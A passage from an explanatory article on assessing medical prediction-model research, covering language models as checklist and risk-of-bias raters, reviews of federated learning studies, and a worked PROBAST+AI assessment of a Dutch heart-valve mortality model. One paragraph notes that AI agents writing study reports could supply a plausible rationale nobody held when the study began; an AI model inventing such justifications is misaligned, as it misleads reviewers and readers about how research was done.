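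Prediction model papers may be easier to fix than clinical trials, because the team usually still has the patient records and can reanalyse them. A peer reviewer with one evening for the invented sepsis paper would do more good by asking for a calibration plot and a better analysis of missing data than by working through all 52 subitems of TRIPOD+AI.

### Language models as checkers

Speich and colleagues want journals to hire expert reviewers to check reporting, as the journal *Trials* has done. Language models would cost far less. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared language models with human raters on checklists and risk-of-bias tools for other kinds of research. Those tasks are similar enough to filling in CLAIM, TRIPOD+AI or PROBAST for the results to be useful, but not similar enough to predict a model's accuracy on any particular item.

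*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on published randomised trials without worked examples. Performance was modest overall. GPT-4o had a macro F1 score of 0.521, where 1 is perfect. This score weights every category equally, so a model cannot do well by marking everything as reported. The models were particularly unreliable at recognising items that a paper had omitted or handled badly. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), Qwen3-Max checked 120 systematic reviews against PRISMA, the reporting guideline for such reviews, with a sensitivity of 95.1% but a specificity of only 49.3%.

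Journals want a checker to find omissions, so one that misses them is of little use. The median paper in Koçak's umbrella review reported 26 of 38 applicable CLAIM items. Suppose a language model correctly identifies 95% of the items a paper reports but only half of those it omits. For the median paper, it would mark about 25 of the 26 reported items and 6 of the 12 missing ones as reported, so compliance would appear to be 81% instead of 68%.

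Rating risk of bias has been harder still for language models. Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, had ChatGPT-o3 rate 50 randomised trials with RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for such trials. The model's ratings were harsher overall than the human reviewers' ratings, but it rated as high risk only 46% of the trials that humans had rated high risk, and 31% of the others. Its median agreement (kappa) was 0.33 with the researchers' own panel and 0.14 with the ratings in the systematic reviews from which the trials came.

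*Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (2025) is more positive. GPT-4o's agreement with human reviewers on the overall rating of randomised trials was well above the lowest figures other studies had reported for pairs of humans, but clearly below the highest, about 80%. It did best on bias from the randomisation process, where it agreed with humans about as often as humans agree with each other. That may be because authors usually describe randomisation in a few explicit sentences.

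*Risk of Bias Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using QUADAS 2* (2025) is the closest of these tests to medical imaging. It compared ChatGPT-4o, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 with human experts on only ten papers, which is too few to show which questions a model can answer reliably.

All of these models came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

### Finding a statement and judging a method

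Filling in a reporting checklist mostly means checking whether a paper contains certain statements. Rating risk of bias also means judging whether the methods were sound. The invented sepsis paper reports that the team chose the version with the highest AUC in the test data. A language model could find that sentence and correctly mark model selection as reported. To answer PROBAST+AI's question on leakage, it would also have to identify that this choice makes the AUC too high. To answer the question on whether clinicians judged the outcome without knowing the predictors, it would have to detect that "Clinicians confirmed all cases of sepsis" does not state what the clinicians knew.

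In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) came close to testing judgement separately from finding the evidence. They gave GPT-5-mini the passages that human raters had already picked out for each domain in 128 observational studies of PFAS, which are long-lasting industrial chemicals. The model gave the same rating as the humans only 64.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. It did worst on selection bias and best on conflicts of interest. This fits the distinction between finding and judging, since authors normally declare their conflicts in a sentence, whereas selection bias depends on how the people in a study differ from those left out.

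Individual human raters matched the final ratings 87.5% to 91.4% of the time, though these figures are somewhat inflated if the final ratings came from settling those same raters' disagreements. Many of the model's errors were also small, such as "probably low" instead of "low". Adam and colleagues think the model may be accurate enough to serve as a second reviewer under human supervision. This is reasonable if the human rates each study before seeing the model's answer. Otherwise the human may simply accept that answer instead of making an independent judgment.

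Agreement on the overall rating is a poor test of a language model using PROBAST, because a program that rated every study as high risk without reading it would have matched Andaur Navarro's team 88% of the time. A useful test has to compare answers to individual questions and show whether the model can identify the few sound studies. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic* (2026) presents a benchmark of this kind for randomised trials, which scores answers to single questions, domain ratings and overall ratings separately. For one of its two tools, it also compares the evidence a model cites with the passages that human raters quoted, which can reveal a correct rating given for the wrong reason.

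Studies that test language models can have the same faults as the prediction models that language models might be used to assess. *Large language models for systematic reviews* examined 229 studies that used language models for tasks in systematic reviewing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies averaged 0.30 for reporting details of the model and 0.12 for information about the protocol. They rarely reported safeguards against overfitting and data leakage, such as fixing the test set in advance. Leakage is a particular concern with published bias ratings, because the ratings may be in a language model's training text.

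For now, the safest use is to have a language model list the items that seem to be missing and quote the passage that supports each item it marks as reported. An editor can check a quotation in seconds, but someone still has to read the paper to find omissions the model overlooked. Repeating Blanco's trial with a language model in place of the expert would show whether authors respond to the model's requests and whether the published papers improve.

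Authors can use language models too. *Agentic AI Framework for Hypothesis-to-Report Clinical Research* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out a study and write it up. The prompt for the report is based on TRIPOD+AI and includes instructions to give a rationale for the prediction model and explain its intended purpose. The language model could supply a plausible rationale that nobody had in mind when the study began. A peer reviewer or a second language model could not detect this from the text alone and would need a protocol dated before the analysis.

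## What systematic reviews of federated learning studies found

After the Cambridge review of covid-19 imaging models, Michael Roberts reviewed federated learning in healthcare with Zhang and colleagues. They searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for work published between January 2015 and February 2023, and found 214 papers that used federated learning on health data. In 125 of them, researchers applied an existing method unchanged. The review covers the other 89, in which researchers proposed a new method.

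This choice affects what the results mean. A computer scientist testing a new averaging rule may need health records only as test data. Ten of the 89 papers also used popular non-medical datasets, such as images of handwritten digits. Their authors had little reason to describe patients in detail. Teams that applied existing methods to a clinical problem may have reported more, but the review can't show whether they did.

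### Five parts of the federated process

Zhang and colleagues divided the process into five components and looked at how each paper handled them. Some papers had new methods for more than one component.

| Component | What happens | Papers with a new method for it | What the reviewers found in the 89 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data processing | Each site prepares its records | 5 | 41 mentioned preprocessing |
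| Local optimisation | Each site trains the model | 26 | 59 named the algorithm that adjusts the parameters |
| Communication | Sites and server exchange updates | 35 | 70 exchanged them unencrypted |
| Aggregation | The server combines the updates | 37 | 38 weighted sites by their number of records |
| Redistribution | The server sends out the new model | 4 | 69 stopped after a preset number of rounds |

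Researchers concentrated on communication and aggregation, which ordinary machine learning doesn't need. Only five papers improved data preparation, although a model's measured performance depends heavily on it.

Most papers did not mention whether any values were missing. Only two considered imputing missing values, and both also deleted variables with many gaps. None discussed what happens when a hospital never records a variable, which is likely in a federation because hospitals order different tests and follow different protocols.

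Almost no team checked whether its sites' records were comparable. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a federation that includes a children's or maternity hospital, whose patients differ in age or sex from those at the other sites. If researchers don't know which site is the specialist hospital, they can't tell whether an unusual update from it reflects different patients or an error in the data.

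Only ten papers released their code, and none released a trained model. The missing code matters more than it would for an ordinary regression, because 83 teams wrote their own federated learning software instead of using an existing package such as Flower, and such software is complicated enough to contain serious mistakes. Nobody outside the team can check the custom software behind at least 73 of the papers. Some written descriptions are also too vague to rebuild the software from. Twenty papers described the sites as exchanging "model parameters" without explaining whether these were the model's weights or the gradients used to change them.

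The fault in the 70 papers with unencrypted exchanges is of a different kind, because leaving out encryption puts patients' privacy at risk but does not change a model's AUC. Many of these exchanges took place within an experiment on existing datasets, where nobody could have intercepted anything. The figure matters mainly because the teams were proposing methods for hospitals.

One of the review's privacy recommendations conflicts with good reporting. Zhang and colleagues prefer that sites never tell the server how many records they hold, because an attacker could use the numbers to target the site with the most data. But federated averaging normally needs those numbers, and TRIPOD-Cluster calls for authors to publish patient characteristics and event counts for each source. Zhang and colleagues also recommend that authors disclose imbalances between sites. For a finished study, publishing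 the counts is the better choice, because readers otherwise can't see whether one hospital supplied most of the data.

A later review suggests that code sharing has improved. *From Challenges and Pitfalls to Recommendations and Opportunities* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined 107 studies published up to May 2024. Of these, 29 (27%) had released their code, compared with 11% in the earlier review. Part of the increase may come from how the studies were selected, because the later review was not limited to new methods. Only one study had released a trained model, and still only two had considered imputation. Only 17 gave details of the training and test data at each site, and 12 set aside a separate group of patients for the final evaluation.

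Li, Xu and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of these studies are unsuitable for clinical use. Their counts of missing details make that plausible, but they do not measure how wrong any particular study's results are.

### Why the reviewers recommended CLAIM and PROBAST

Zhang and colleagues called on researchers to develop a checklist for federated learning methods. They recommended that, until one exists, authors and reviewers use CLAIM to assess how completely a paper describes its data and model, and PROBAST to assess bias.

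As a stopgap this makes sense, because much of what the 89 papers left out has nothing to do with federation. CLAIM already covers preprocessing, missing data, the source of the starting weights and the training settings. A team that completed the form would have noticed most of these gaps before submitting its paper. CLAIM is written for images, however, and only about a third of the papers used them. For the 21 papers on health records or other tabular data, the 2015 version of TRIPOD would have been a better choice. (TRIPOD+AI did not exist yet.)

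The reviewers did not use CLAIM or PROBAST themselves. They explain in their limitations section that they had found no suitable approach for federated papers, and that it was unclear how to extend either tool to them fairly. They could still reasonably recommend the tools to others, because an author who uses a checklist as a set of reminders loses little if some items fit badly, whereas raters who compare 89 papers need every item to mean the same thing each time. The raters would have to decide, for example, whether a paper has reported its preprocessing if it describes the procedure at only one of ten hospitals.

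### Three reviews that used PROBAST

Three other teams used the original PROBAST. Crowson, Moukheiber and colleagues (2022) rated models for any disease in *A systematic review of federated learning applications for biomedical data*. Tahir, Jung and colleagues (2025) rated models that predict death in *Federated Learning-Based Model for Predicting Mortality*. The cardiovascular review by Li and colleagues covers screening, diagnosis, prognosis and treatment.

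| | Any disease (2022) | Mortality (2025) | Cardiovascular disease (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched up to | October 2020 | June 2024 | December 2025 |
| Studies | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| Simulated federations | Excluded | Included | Included |
| High risk of bias | 6 (46%) | 4 (44%) | 18 (82%) |
| Other ratings | 7 low or unclear | 5 low | 2 low, 2 unclear |
| Main source of high ratings | Not stated | Analysis domain | Analysis domain |
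| Studies that reported calibration | 5 | 0 | 2, and 1 partly |

The three articles discuss the four domains only in general terms and leave the ratings of individual studies to supplements or a figure.

#### Any disease

Crowson and colleagues had the strictest definition of a federation, excluding simulations and requiring geographically separate sites. Of the 99 papers they read in full, 13 met this and their other criteria, and nearly half of those were about cancer. The largest federation they included had 28,000 patients from 50 real hospitals, but it used a public dataset in which those hospitals' records had already been pooled.

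Three of the 13 models outline bleeding or a tumour on a scan rather than estimate a patient's risk. Their developers measured how well the outline overlapped with a reference outline, in one study using only 27 scans. A rater has to interpret PROBAST's questions about predictors or calibration loosely to apply them to these models.

Crowson and colleagues do not explain why particular studies got a high rating, but they note that only one of the 13 teams explicitly examined potential bias in its data and modelling. They also checked the studies against TRIPOD and found that most met its main requirements, except those on handling missing data and on how each predictor alone was related to the outcome.

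Some of the extracted data conflict. Crowson and colleagues write that three studies described their inclusion criteria in detail, but their table lists nine. The table also lists ten studies as reporting how they handled missing data, although this was one of the two things found lacking in the TRIPOD assessment. PROBAST ratings for participants and analysis depend on these details, so the conflicts make the figure of 46% less reliable.

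Unusually for reviewers of federated learning, Crowson and colleagues doubt that it is the best approach for electronic health records. They argue that bias is already hard to find in pooled data and will be harder to find if each team sees only its own patients. They would prefer such collaborations to create a de-identified dataset from many institutions and share it with other researchers. A shared dataset would make a PROBAST assessment easier, but hospitals that chose federation because they could not share their records could not contribute to it.

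#### Mortality

Tahir and colleagues examined whether federated models predict death as well as centralised ones. They included only studies that compared the two by AUC, which left nine of 1,228 records. Training a centralised model requires pooling the data, so this criterion excluded federations of hospitals that could not share theirs.

One of the nine studies divided the patients of a single Singapore hospital into ten simulated sites. Two others used MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database with the leaky diagnosis codes. Both MIMIC-III studies received a low risk-of-bias rating, although all their sites were parts of one hospital's data. Those ratings aren't necessarily mistaken, because PROBAST has no question about whether a study's sites are real or simulated.

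The four high ratings mostly came from the analysis domain. The studies did not report how many values were missing, handled missing values badly, or did not explain how they dealt with complexities in the data. One also received an "unclear" rating for participants because it gave no information on preprocessing.

The five ratings of low risk of bias are harder to justify. None of the nine studies reported calibration, and according to Tahir and colleagues all of them relied on internal validation. Under PROBAST's rules, either gap can be enough for a high-risk rating. A very large dataset can make up for the lack of external validation, and some of these datasets may have been large enough (the median was 28,000 patients), but size does not make up for missing calibration.

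Tahir and colleagues rated all nine studies as low concern for applicability because every model predicted death, which matched their review question. This test is too narrow, because a model built on intensive care patients may be of little use in an emergency department, even for predicting the same outcome.

The pooled AUC was 0.81 for federated models and 0.82 for centralised ones, with wide and almost identical confidence intervals. This comparison is probably more reliable than either number, because a team that dropped every patient with a missing value did so for both models, which likely biased both AUCs in the same direction. Reviewers use PROBAST to judge how trustworthy each AUC is, not the difference between them. The result applies only to federations like those studied, and may not hold where hospitals record different variables or drop out during training.

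#### Cardiovascular disease

Li and colleagues searched for studies published from 2022 to 2025 with "federated learning" in the title or abstract. They accepted simulations but classified them separately and gave them less weight. Of the 22 studies they included, eight were about diagnosis, seven about prognosis, four about early screening and three about treatment.

Two reviewers rated each study independently and judged 18 of the 22 to be at high risk of bias. They attributed this mainly to the analysis domain, because studies did little to assess calibration, did too little external or temporal validation, and did not fully report how their models were developed. They warned particularly against trusting a high accuracy or AUC from a study with simulated sites or only internal validation.

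### Real hospitals, outside tests and calibration

Besides the PROBAST ratings, Li and colleagues recorded how close each study came to clinical use.

| What the study had | Studies | Share of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Real separate sites | 9 | 41% |
| Partly distributed data, such as several public datasets used as sites | 5 | 23% |
| Simulated sites | 8 | 36% |
| A test at held-out sites or in an external group of patients | 6 | 27% |
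| A test on patients from a later period | 1 | 5% |
| Calibration results | 2, and 1 partly | 9% |
| A clear description of privacy or security measures | 11 | 50% |
| A formal analysis of subgroups or fairness | 0 | 0% |
| A full plan for monitoring or updating the model in use | 0 | 0% |

The count of six outside tests may be slightly low. In the heart muscle study in which equal weights raised the AUC, the researchers left out one centre at a time, which seems to be held-out-site validation, but Li and colleagues label it cross-validation.

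The share of studies with real sites also depends on how reviewers define a real site. Li and colleagues counted any study whose sites were independent institutions or clinically distinct. Li, Xu and colleagues found that only 10 of their 107 studies (9%) involved real-world deployment in a distributed clinical setting, although 37 had divided the data along natural lines, such as by hospital. A national registry split by hospital could count as a real federation or a simulated one, depending on the reviewer, as could the GUSTO-I trial split by region.

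The screening studies show why outside tests matter. Two tested a model on held-out data from the dataset used to build it, and reported accuracies of 99% and 95%. The other two tested models for detecting abnormal heart sounds on recordings from a different database, and reported accuracies of 84% and 65%. The tasks differed, so the type of test may not explain the whole gap. The 65% was for a model whose sites had started from a shared sample of 10% of the data, which hospitals might not be allowed to create. Without that sample, accuracy was 62%.

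One of the 22 studies used a Dutch registry to predict death within 30 days of catheter-based heart valve replacement, treating 16 hospitals as sites. The federated model's AUC was 0.67, almost the same as the centralised model's 0.68 and slightly better than the 0.65 for models trained at single hospitals. However, when the researchers tested the federated model at hospitals left out of training, its calibration varied between them. AUCs alone would not have shown this variation, and most of the other papers in the review gave no calibration results.

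External validation can also strengthen the case for federated learning. Researchers from hospitals in the United States and Japan trained a federated model to detect the same heart muscle disease from electrocardiograms and ultrasound. In external validation, its AUCs were 0.90 to 0.96, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 for models trained at a single site.

Federation doesn't always help the participating sites. In a study of emergency patients at two Korean hospitals, the local model had an AUC of 0.910 and the federated model 0.896, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The result varied by hospital and by outcome. This was the only one of the 22 studies with a test on later patients, so its less favorable result deserves some weight.

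Li and colleagues propose a minimum reporting list that includes whether a federation is real, how it defines its sites and how the model performs at each.

### Can the shares at high risk be compared?

The share of cardiovascular studies at high risk of bias is 82%, nearly twice the 46% and 44% in the other two reviews. These shares are based on few studies, and in the mortality review, changing the rating of one study would move the share by 11 percentage points. The difference does not show that federated research has got worse since 2020, or that heart researchers do it especially badly.

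Selection probably explains some of the gap. Crowson and colleagues excluded simulated federations, while 13 of the 22 cardiovascular studies had simulated or only partly distributed sites. If all 13 were rated at high risk, the other five high-risk ratings would belong to the nine studies with real sites, a share of 56%, which is not far from 46%. Selection by type of site could not explain more of the gap than this, because if any of the 13 were at low or unclear risk, more than five of the nine must have been at high risk.

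The reviewers also appear to have applied PROBAST differently, most clearly on calibration. Li and colleagues name calibration as a main reason for rating studies at high risk of bias, whereas the mortality review rated five studies at low risk although they reported no calibration results. Crowson and colleagues' table lists no calibration for eight of their 13 studies, but they rated only six of the 13 at high risk, so at least two studies without calibration were not rated at high risk.

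If missing calibration results were enough for a high risk-of-bias rating in all three reviews, the share of studies with that rating would be at least 62% in the 2022 review, 100% in the mortality review and at least 86% in the cardiovascular review. The mortality studies would go from the best result to the worst. This rule would be too crude for actual use, because calibration means little for a model that outlines tumours, but it shows how much the ranking depends on a single question.

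Raters can also disagree about what a study did. The mortality and cardiovascular reviews both include a study that predicts death in patients with blood clots in the lungs. Tahir and colleagues rated it as low risk and state that all the studies they reviewed had only internal validation. Li and colleagues list it as a federation of five Chinese hospitals, with further hospitals held out for testing. If Li and colleagues are right, the study had better validation than Tahir and colleagues reported. Tahir and colleagues also describe its patients as having had a pulmonary thromboendarterectomy, an operation to remove such clots, but the study's title refers to the clots themselves.

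Neither of these two reviews reports how often its raters agreed before discussion, so readers cannot estimate how much of the gap comes from individual judgement. The conflicting reviews of diabetes after pregnancy suggest it could be a lot. Besides the lenient earlier review, *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes* describes a second one that found more problems, including several models at high risk of bias because of their predictors. Both reviews used the original PROBAST, so the tool cannot explain the difference, although their choice of studies might.

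For the same reasons, the two lower shares are not good evidence that federated studies are sounder than other machine learning studies. Andaur Navarro's team rated 88% of the machine learning studies in its audit at high risk of bias. Federation could help with one common fault, having too few patients with the outcome, because adding hospitals usually adds such patients. But the 2022 review includes studies with only 268 and 287 patients, and federated studies also have problems with missing data and calibration. A more lenient reading of the questions is a more likely explanation for most of the difference.

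A better comparison would need one team to rate federated and conventional models that predict the same outcome, using written rules, and to publish its answer to every signalling question. Readers could then exclude the calibration question, or any other they disagree with, and see whether the result changes.

### Reviewers who wrote their own questions

Reviews that apply CLAIM or PROBAST+AI specifically to federated studies are hard to find. The cardiovascular review came out 15 months after PROBAST+AI but still used the 2019 version of PROBAST. Several other teams recently decided that no existing tool was suitable.

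Touhami, Ahmad Fauzi and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning for Histopathology Image Classification*, reviewed 24 studies of models that classify microscope images of tissue. The accuracies they collected range from 69% to nearly 100%. They write that they found no suitable risk-of-bias tool because their review was about machine learning in medicine. That reason is unconvincing, since PROBAST+AI is designed for prediction models of this kind and many of the studies diagnose disease. They instead used 12 questions of their own, each scored 1 for "yes", 0 for "partially yes" and −1 for "no", so readers cannot compare the results with PROBAST ratings of other studies.

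*Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026) has a better reason for not using a standard tool, because its 38 studies include new methods, evaluations, proposed frameworks and case studies, and no standard tool covers all of these. The reviewers rated the studies as high, moderate or low quality by criteria that include the depth of their ethical discussion. This may suit a review of ethics, but the depth of a study's ethical discussion does not show whether its performance results, such as an AUC, are reliable.

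A home-made score can distort which evidence a review includes when reviewers use it to exclude studies. *A Systematic Review of Federated and Cloud Computing Approaches* (2025), which covers models that predict mental health risks, scored 31 studies on five questions worth up to two points each and excluded those with fewer than seven points, leaving 17. Only one question concerns the dataset, sample size and performance measures, so a study could get zero on it and still pass with eight points from the other four. Another question is whether the system uses cloud or edge computing (processing on or near the device that collects the data). A careful study that used neither would lose two points for something unrelated to the quality of its evidence.

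The dental review *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation* (2026) takes a more sensible approach. It used QUADAS-2 for studies of diagnostic accuracy and PROBAST for prediction models. The reviewers added their own appraisal only where those tools did not fully capture the sources of bias, as in some federated and segmentation studies, and they did not turn it into a separate pooled score. Readers can still compare the standard ratings with those in other reviews and see which concerns the reviewers added.

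## A federated mortality model assessed question by question

PROBAST+AI has no question about federated learning, but most of its questions apply to federated models. *Performance of federated learning-based models in the Dutch TAVI population* (Yordanov, Ravelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the Dutch heart valve model included in the cardiovascular review and, unusually, reports its calibration at each of the 16 hospitals. The study is therefore a good test of which questions become harder to answer when a model is federated.

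The model predicts death within 30 days of catheter-based valve replacement (TAVI). The data came from the Dutch national heart registry and covered every hospital in the country that performed the procedure between 2013 and 2021. The team excluded 1,028 patients with no recorded outcome, which left 16,661 records. About 570 of these patients (3.4%) died, and the death rate ranged from 1.2% to 5.8% across hospitals.

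### Four ways to train the model

The team compared four strategies. All of them used logistic regression with LASSO, a penalty that shrinks weak effects and drops many predictors altogether.

- **Pooled:** one model trained on all the records together.
- **Local:** a separate model for each hospital.
- **Ensemble:** the average of the local models' predictions.
- **Federated averaging:** each hospital ran LASSO on its own records, the hospitals "voted" on which predictors to keep, and they then trained one model in rounds.

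The team tested the models by cross-validation. It also tested them on each hospital in turn after training on the other 15. It counted a hospital as miscalibrated if the 95% confidence interval for the calibration intercept excluded 0 or the interval for the slope excluded 1.

| Strategy | AUC in cross-validation | AUC at left-out hospitals (range) | Calibration slope at left-out hospitals | Miscalibrated hospitals |
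|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.68 | 0.68 (0.62–0.76) | 0.88 | 7 of 16 |
| Federated averaging | 0.67 | 0.68 (0.56–0.80) | 1.04 | 7 of 16 |
| Ensemble | 0.67 | 0.67 (0.46–0.76) | 0.97 | 6 of 16 |
| Local | 0.65 | Not tested | Not tested | 13 of 14, in cross-validation |

Federated averaging did about as well as pooling the data. The 0.65 for local models probably understates the benefit of collaborating, because it leaves out cases where a hospital had too few deaths to fit a model.

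Two details limit what the result shows about real federations. The team simulated the federation, running every experiment on one desktop computer with records the registry had already pooled. They also recalibrated the federated model by pooling each training patient's prediction and outcome and fitting a new intercept and slope. Without this step, the model's calibration was significantly worse, although its AUC was not. Hospitals that cannot share patients' outcomes could not recalibrate this way. They could fit the intercept and slope by exchanging only totals, which should give nearly the same result, but Yordanov and colleagues did not test this.

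### An illustrative assessment

Suppose a systematic reviewer wants to know how well the federated averaging model would predict deaths at a hospital that took no part in training. The table covers the PROBAST+AI questions that matter most here. The answers are illustrative, not published ratings.

| Part | Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.3 Representative participants | Probably yes | All hospitals took part, but 6% of patients had no recorded outcome |
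| Both | 2.1 Same predictor definitions | Probably yes | All data came from one national registry |
| Both | 2.2 Same preprocessing | Probably yes | One team prepared all the data |
| Both | 2.4 Predictors available | Yes | Hospitals collected them before the procedure |
| Both | 3.2 Same outcome definition | Yes | Deaths came from municipal records |
| Both | 4.3 Missing data | Probably yes | The team imputed missing predictor values |
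| Development | 4.1 Sample size | Probably no | The total was slightly short, and each hospital had few deaths |
| Development | 4.5 Overfitting | Yes | The team used LASSO |
| Evaluation | 4.2 Sample size | Probably yes | There were about 570 deaths, but only 35 at an average hospital |
| Evaluation | 4.5 Leakage avoided | Probably yes | The team left out whole hospitals |
| Evaluation | 4.7 Performance measures | Yes | The team reported discrimination and calibration |

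Based on these answers, the evaluation has a low risk of bias. The main reservation is the missing outcomes, for which the team excluded nearly twice as many patients as died. These exclusions introduce little bias if the municipal records were incomplete for reasons unrelated to death. The rating for the quality of development depends on how the reviewer judges the sample size.

Many of the favourable answers depend on the registry, which gave the hospitals common definitions and let one team see all the data. A federation without a registry would be harder to assess.

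### When each hospital prepares its own data

One candidate predictor was serum creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. Some laboratories report it in milligrams per decilitre and others in micromoles per litre, and the same result is a number about 88 times larger in the second unit. An analyst with the pooled data would see two clusters of values and correct the units. In a federation, each hospital sees only its own values, which look normal. The server receives coefficients on two different scales and averages them into one that is wrong for both units.

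An error of this kind occurred during the development of FLIP, a federated learning platform for hospitals. Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues (2026) report in *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* that a faulty preprocessing step fed chest X-rays to a model sideways. Every performance measure fell, but the software raised no error. The team now tests the preprocessing code automatically whenever it changes.

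Even correct preprocessing can be hard to classify. Suppose every hospital standardises age by subtracting its own mean and dividing by its own standard deviation. An 84-year-old gets a value of 1 at a hospital with a mean age of 78 and a standard deviation of 6, and 0.33 at a hospital with a mean of 82 and the same standard deviation. The hospitals followed the same rule, but the model receives different numbers for patients of the same age. The wording of question 2.2, whether preprocessing was "similar for all participants", does not settle whether this is acceptable.

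Outcomes raise the same problem when they depend on judgement. Death within 30 days means the same thing everywhere, but one hospital might identify sepsis from diagnosis codes and another from a doctor's review of the notes. If a paper describes only the coordinating team's instructions, it does not show what each hospital did, and reviewers should answer "no information" unless the paper gives other evidence, such as the mean and range of each predictor and the outcome rate at every site.

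### Sample size in total or at each hospital

The Dutch study had 33 candidate predictors and about 17 deaths for each, which satisfies the old rule of ten deaths per predictor. At the study's death rate of 3.4%, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to an R² of roughly 0.014. With that R², one parameter per predictor and the usual shrinkage factor of 0.9, Riley's sample size formula requires about 21,000 patients, but the study had 16,661. LASSO reduces the harm from this shortfall, so a reviewer who looked only at the total could reasonably answer "probably yes".

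But each hospital chose predictors from its own records before the vote. An average hospital had about 1,040 patients and 35 deaths, or one death per candidate predictor. The team could not fit a local model at two hospitals, and at three others fitting failed in more than half of the ten rounds of cross-validation.

These small numbers probably affected which predictors the federated model used. The pooled model included six predictors that no other strategy selected, among them dialysis, a recent heart attack and a critical condition before the procedure. If few patients at any one hospital have such a condition, a local analysis can easily miss its effect.

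Reviewers therefore need to consider the total sample size when assessing coefficients that all the hospitals estimate together, and each hospital's own sample size when assessing anything it does alone, such as selecting predictors or imputing missing values. In this study, the small local samples seem to have had little effect on the AUC, which was within 0.01 of the pooled model's.

### A variable that one hospital never records

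The team dropped any variable with more than 30% of its values missing, which excluded only frailty. A limit on the overall share of missing values doesn't account for how they are spread across hospitals. If 16 hospitals of equal size each lack a quarter of their values for a variable, each can estimate the missing values from those it has. If four of the hospitals never record the variable and the other 12 always do, the overall share missing is still 25%, so the variable is kept, but those four hospitals have no values of their own to estimate from.

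Yordanov and colleagues imputed missing values separately within each hospital for the federated model, as a real federation might have to. A hospital that never recorded a predictor would need a different solution:

- The federation could drop the variable everywhere, which loses information that the other hospitals have.
- It could send the hospital an imputation model from elsewhere, which assumes that the variable is related to the other predictors in the same way at both places.
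- It could train a second model without the variable for hospitals that lack it, and test both models.

Question 4.3 concerns "participants with missing or censored data". A reviewer could answer "yes" because a paper used multiple imputation, without noticing that one hospital had no values to impute from. A table of missing values by hospital would show this.

### One patient at two hospitals

Splitting data by patient prevents one kind of leakage, but hospitals in a federation may not know which patients they share. Suppose a man has a scan at hospital A, which takes part in training, and another a month later at hospital B, which is held out for testing. If the hospitals cannot link their records, he counts as two people and can appear in both the training and test data, even though the team held out a whole hospital.

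The effect depends on the model. The Dutch article does not state how the team handled patients who had the procedure twice, but a few duplicates would hardly change the AUC of a regression with about 20 predictors and thousands of patients, because such a model cannot memorise individuals. A large neural network trained on scans, however, could recognise a patient's anatomy. Hospitals can look for shared patients by comparing scrambled identifiers, as they do in vertical federation. If they have not, the paper should at least report an estimate of how many patients move between them.

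Leakage can also occur if hospitals keep adding records during training. If a site redraws its random split each time its data change, some test patients will move into the training set. *TrainTracks* (Elwes, Jaberansary and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that avoids this. In its example, a new brain scan arrives at one of two German hospitals after 50 passes through the data. Training continues on the original data, and the system notifies the researcher, who can decide whether to start again.

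### Pooled calibration and calibration at each site

Question 4.7 covers calibration but does not specify that a multi-site study should report it for each site. This is the most serious gap for a federated model, because its errors at different hospitals can cancel out when results are pooled.

In the earlier example of two hospitals with 1,000 patients each, the model predicted an average risk of 10% at both, but 5% died at hospital A and 15% at hospital B. If it gave every patient the same 10% risk, the pooled calibration intercept is 0, which is ideal. Each hospital's own intercept is the difference between the observed and predicted log odds:

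A: ln(0.05 / 0.95) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) = −0.75

B: ln(0.15 / 0.85) − ln(0.10 / 0.90) = +0.46

A calibration plot of all 2,000 patients would show neither error.

If the hospitals differ in size, the model's predictions are usually worse for the smaller one. Suppose A has 8,000 patients and B has 2,000, with the same death rates as before. The overall rate is now 7%, and a model that predicts 7% for everyone still looks perfectly calibrated on the pooled data. At A it predicts 560 deaths when 400 occur. At B it predicts 140, fewer than half of the 300 that occur.

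The Dutch results show a milder form of the same pattern. At the left-out hospitals, the federated model's average calibration intercept was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.18), but the model was miscalibrated at seven of the 16. Chance alone would explain only one or two of these. A rough calculation from the confidence interval suggests that the hospitals' intercepts had a standard deviation of about 0.3. A patient with a predicted risk of 3.4% would then have a true risk of about 2.5% at a hospital one standard deviation below the average and about 4.5% at one a standard deviation above it.

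The count of seven is a poor summary because it depends on hospital size. If the model predicts ten deaths at a small hospital and five occur, it has predicted twice the observed risk, but the confidence interval for the intercept still includes 0, so the hospital does not count as miscalibrated. A plot of each hospital's intercept with its confidence interval would be more informative.

The pooled model was also miscalibrated at seven hospitals, so federation did not cause these errors. The likely cause is that hospitals differ in ways the predictors do not capture. Before using either model, a hospital should check it on its own patients and, if necessary, adjust the intercept.

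### What no question names

Several features of federated training have no question of their own in PROBAST+AI, although a reviewer can consider some of them under existing questions.

| Feature | Possible effect | Closest question |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation weights | Make the model fit some hospitals' patients better than others' | Evaluation 4.5, if the team chose the weights on test data |
| Number of rounds | Too few leave the model undertrained, and too many may overfit it | Development 4.5 |
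| Site dropout | Reduces the influence of that site's patients | 1.3 |
| Privacy noise | Makes predictions less accurate | None |
| Simulated sites | Hide practical problems and differences in data preparation | None |

A paper that reports only "we used federated learning" omits the method of aggregation, which can greatly affect performance. One study in the review by Li and colleagues trained models to outline parts of the heart on ultrasound at three sites that had labelled their images incompletely. Federated averaging scored 50 out of 100 for overlap with the reference outlines, and another federated method scored nearly 80.

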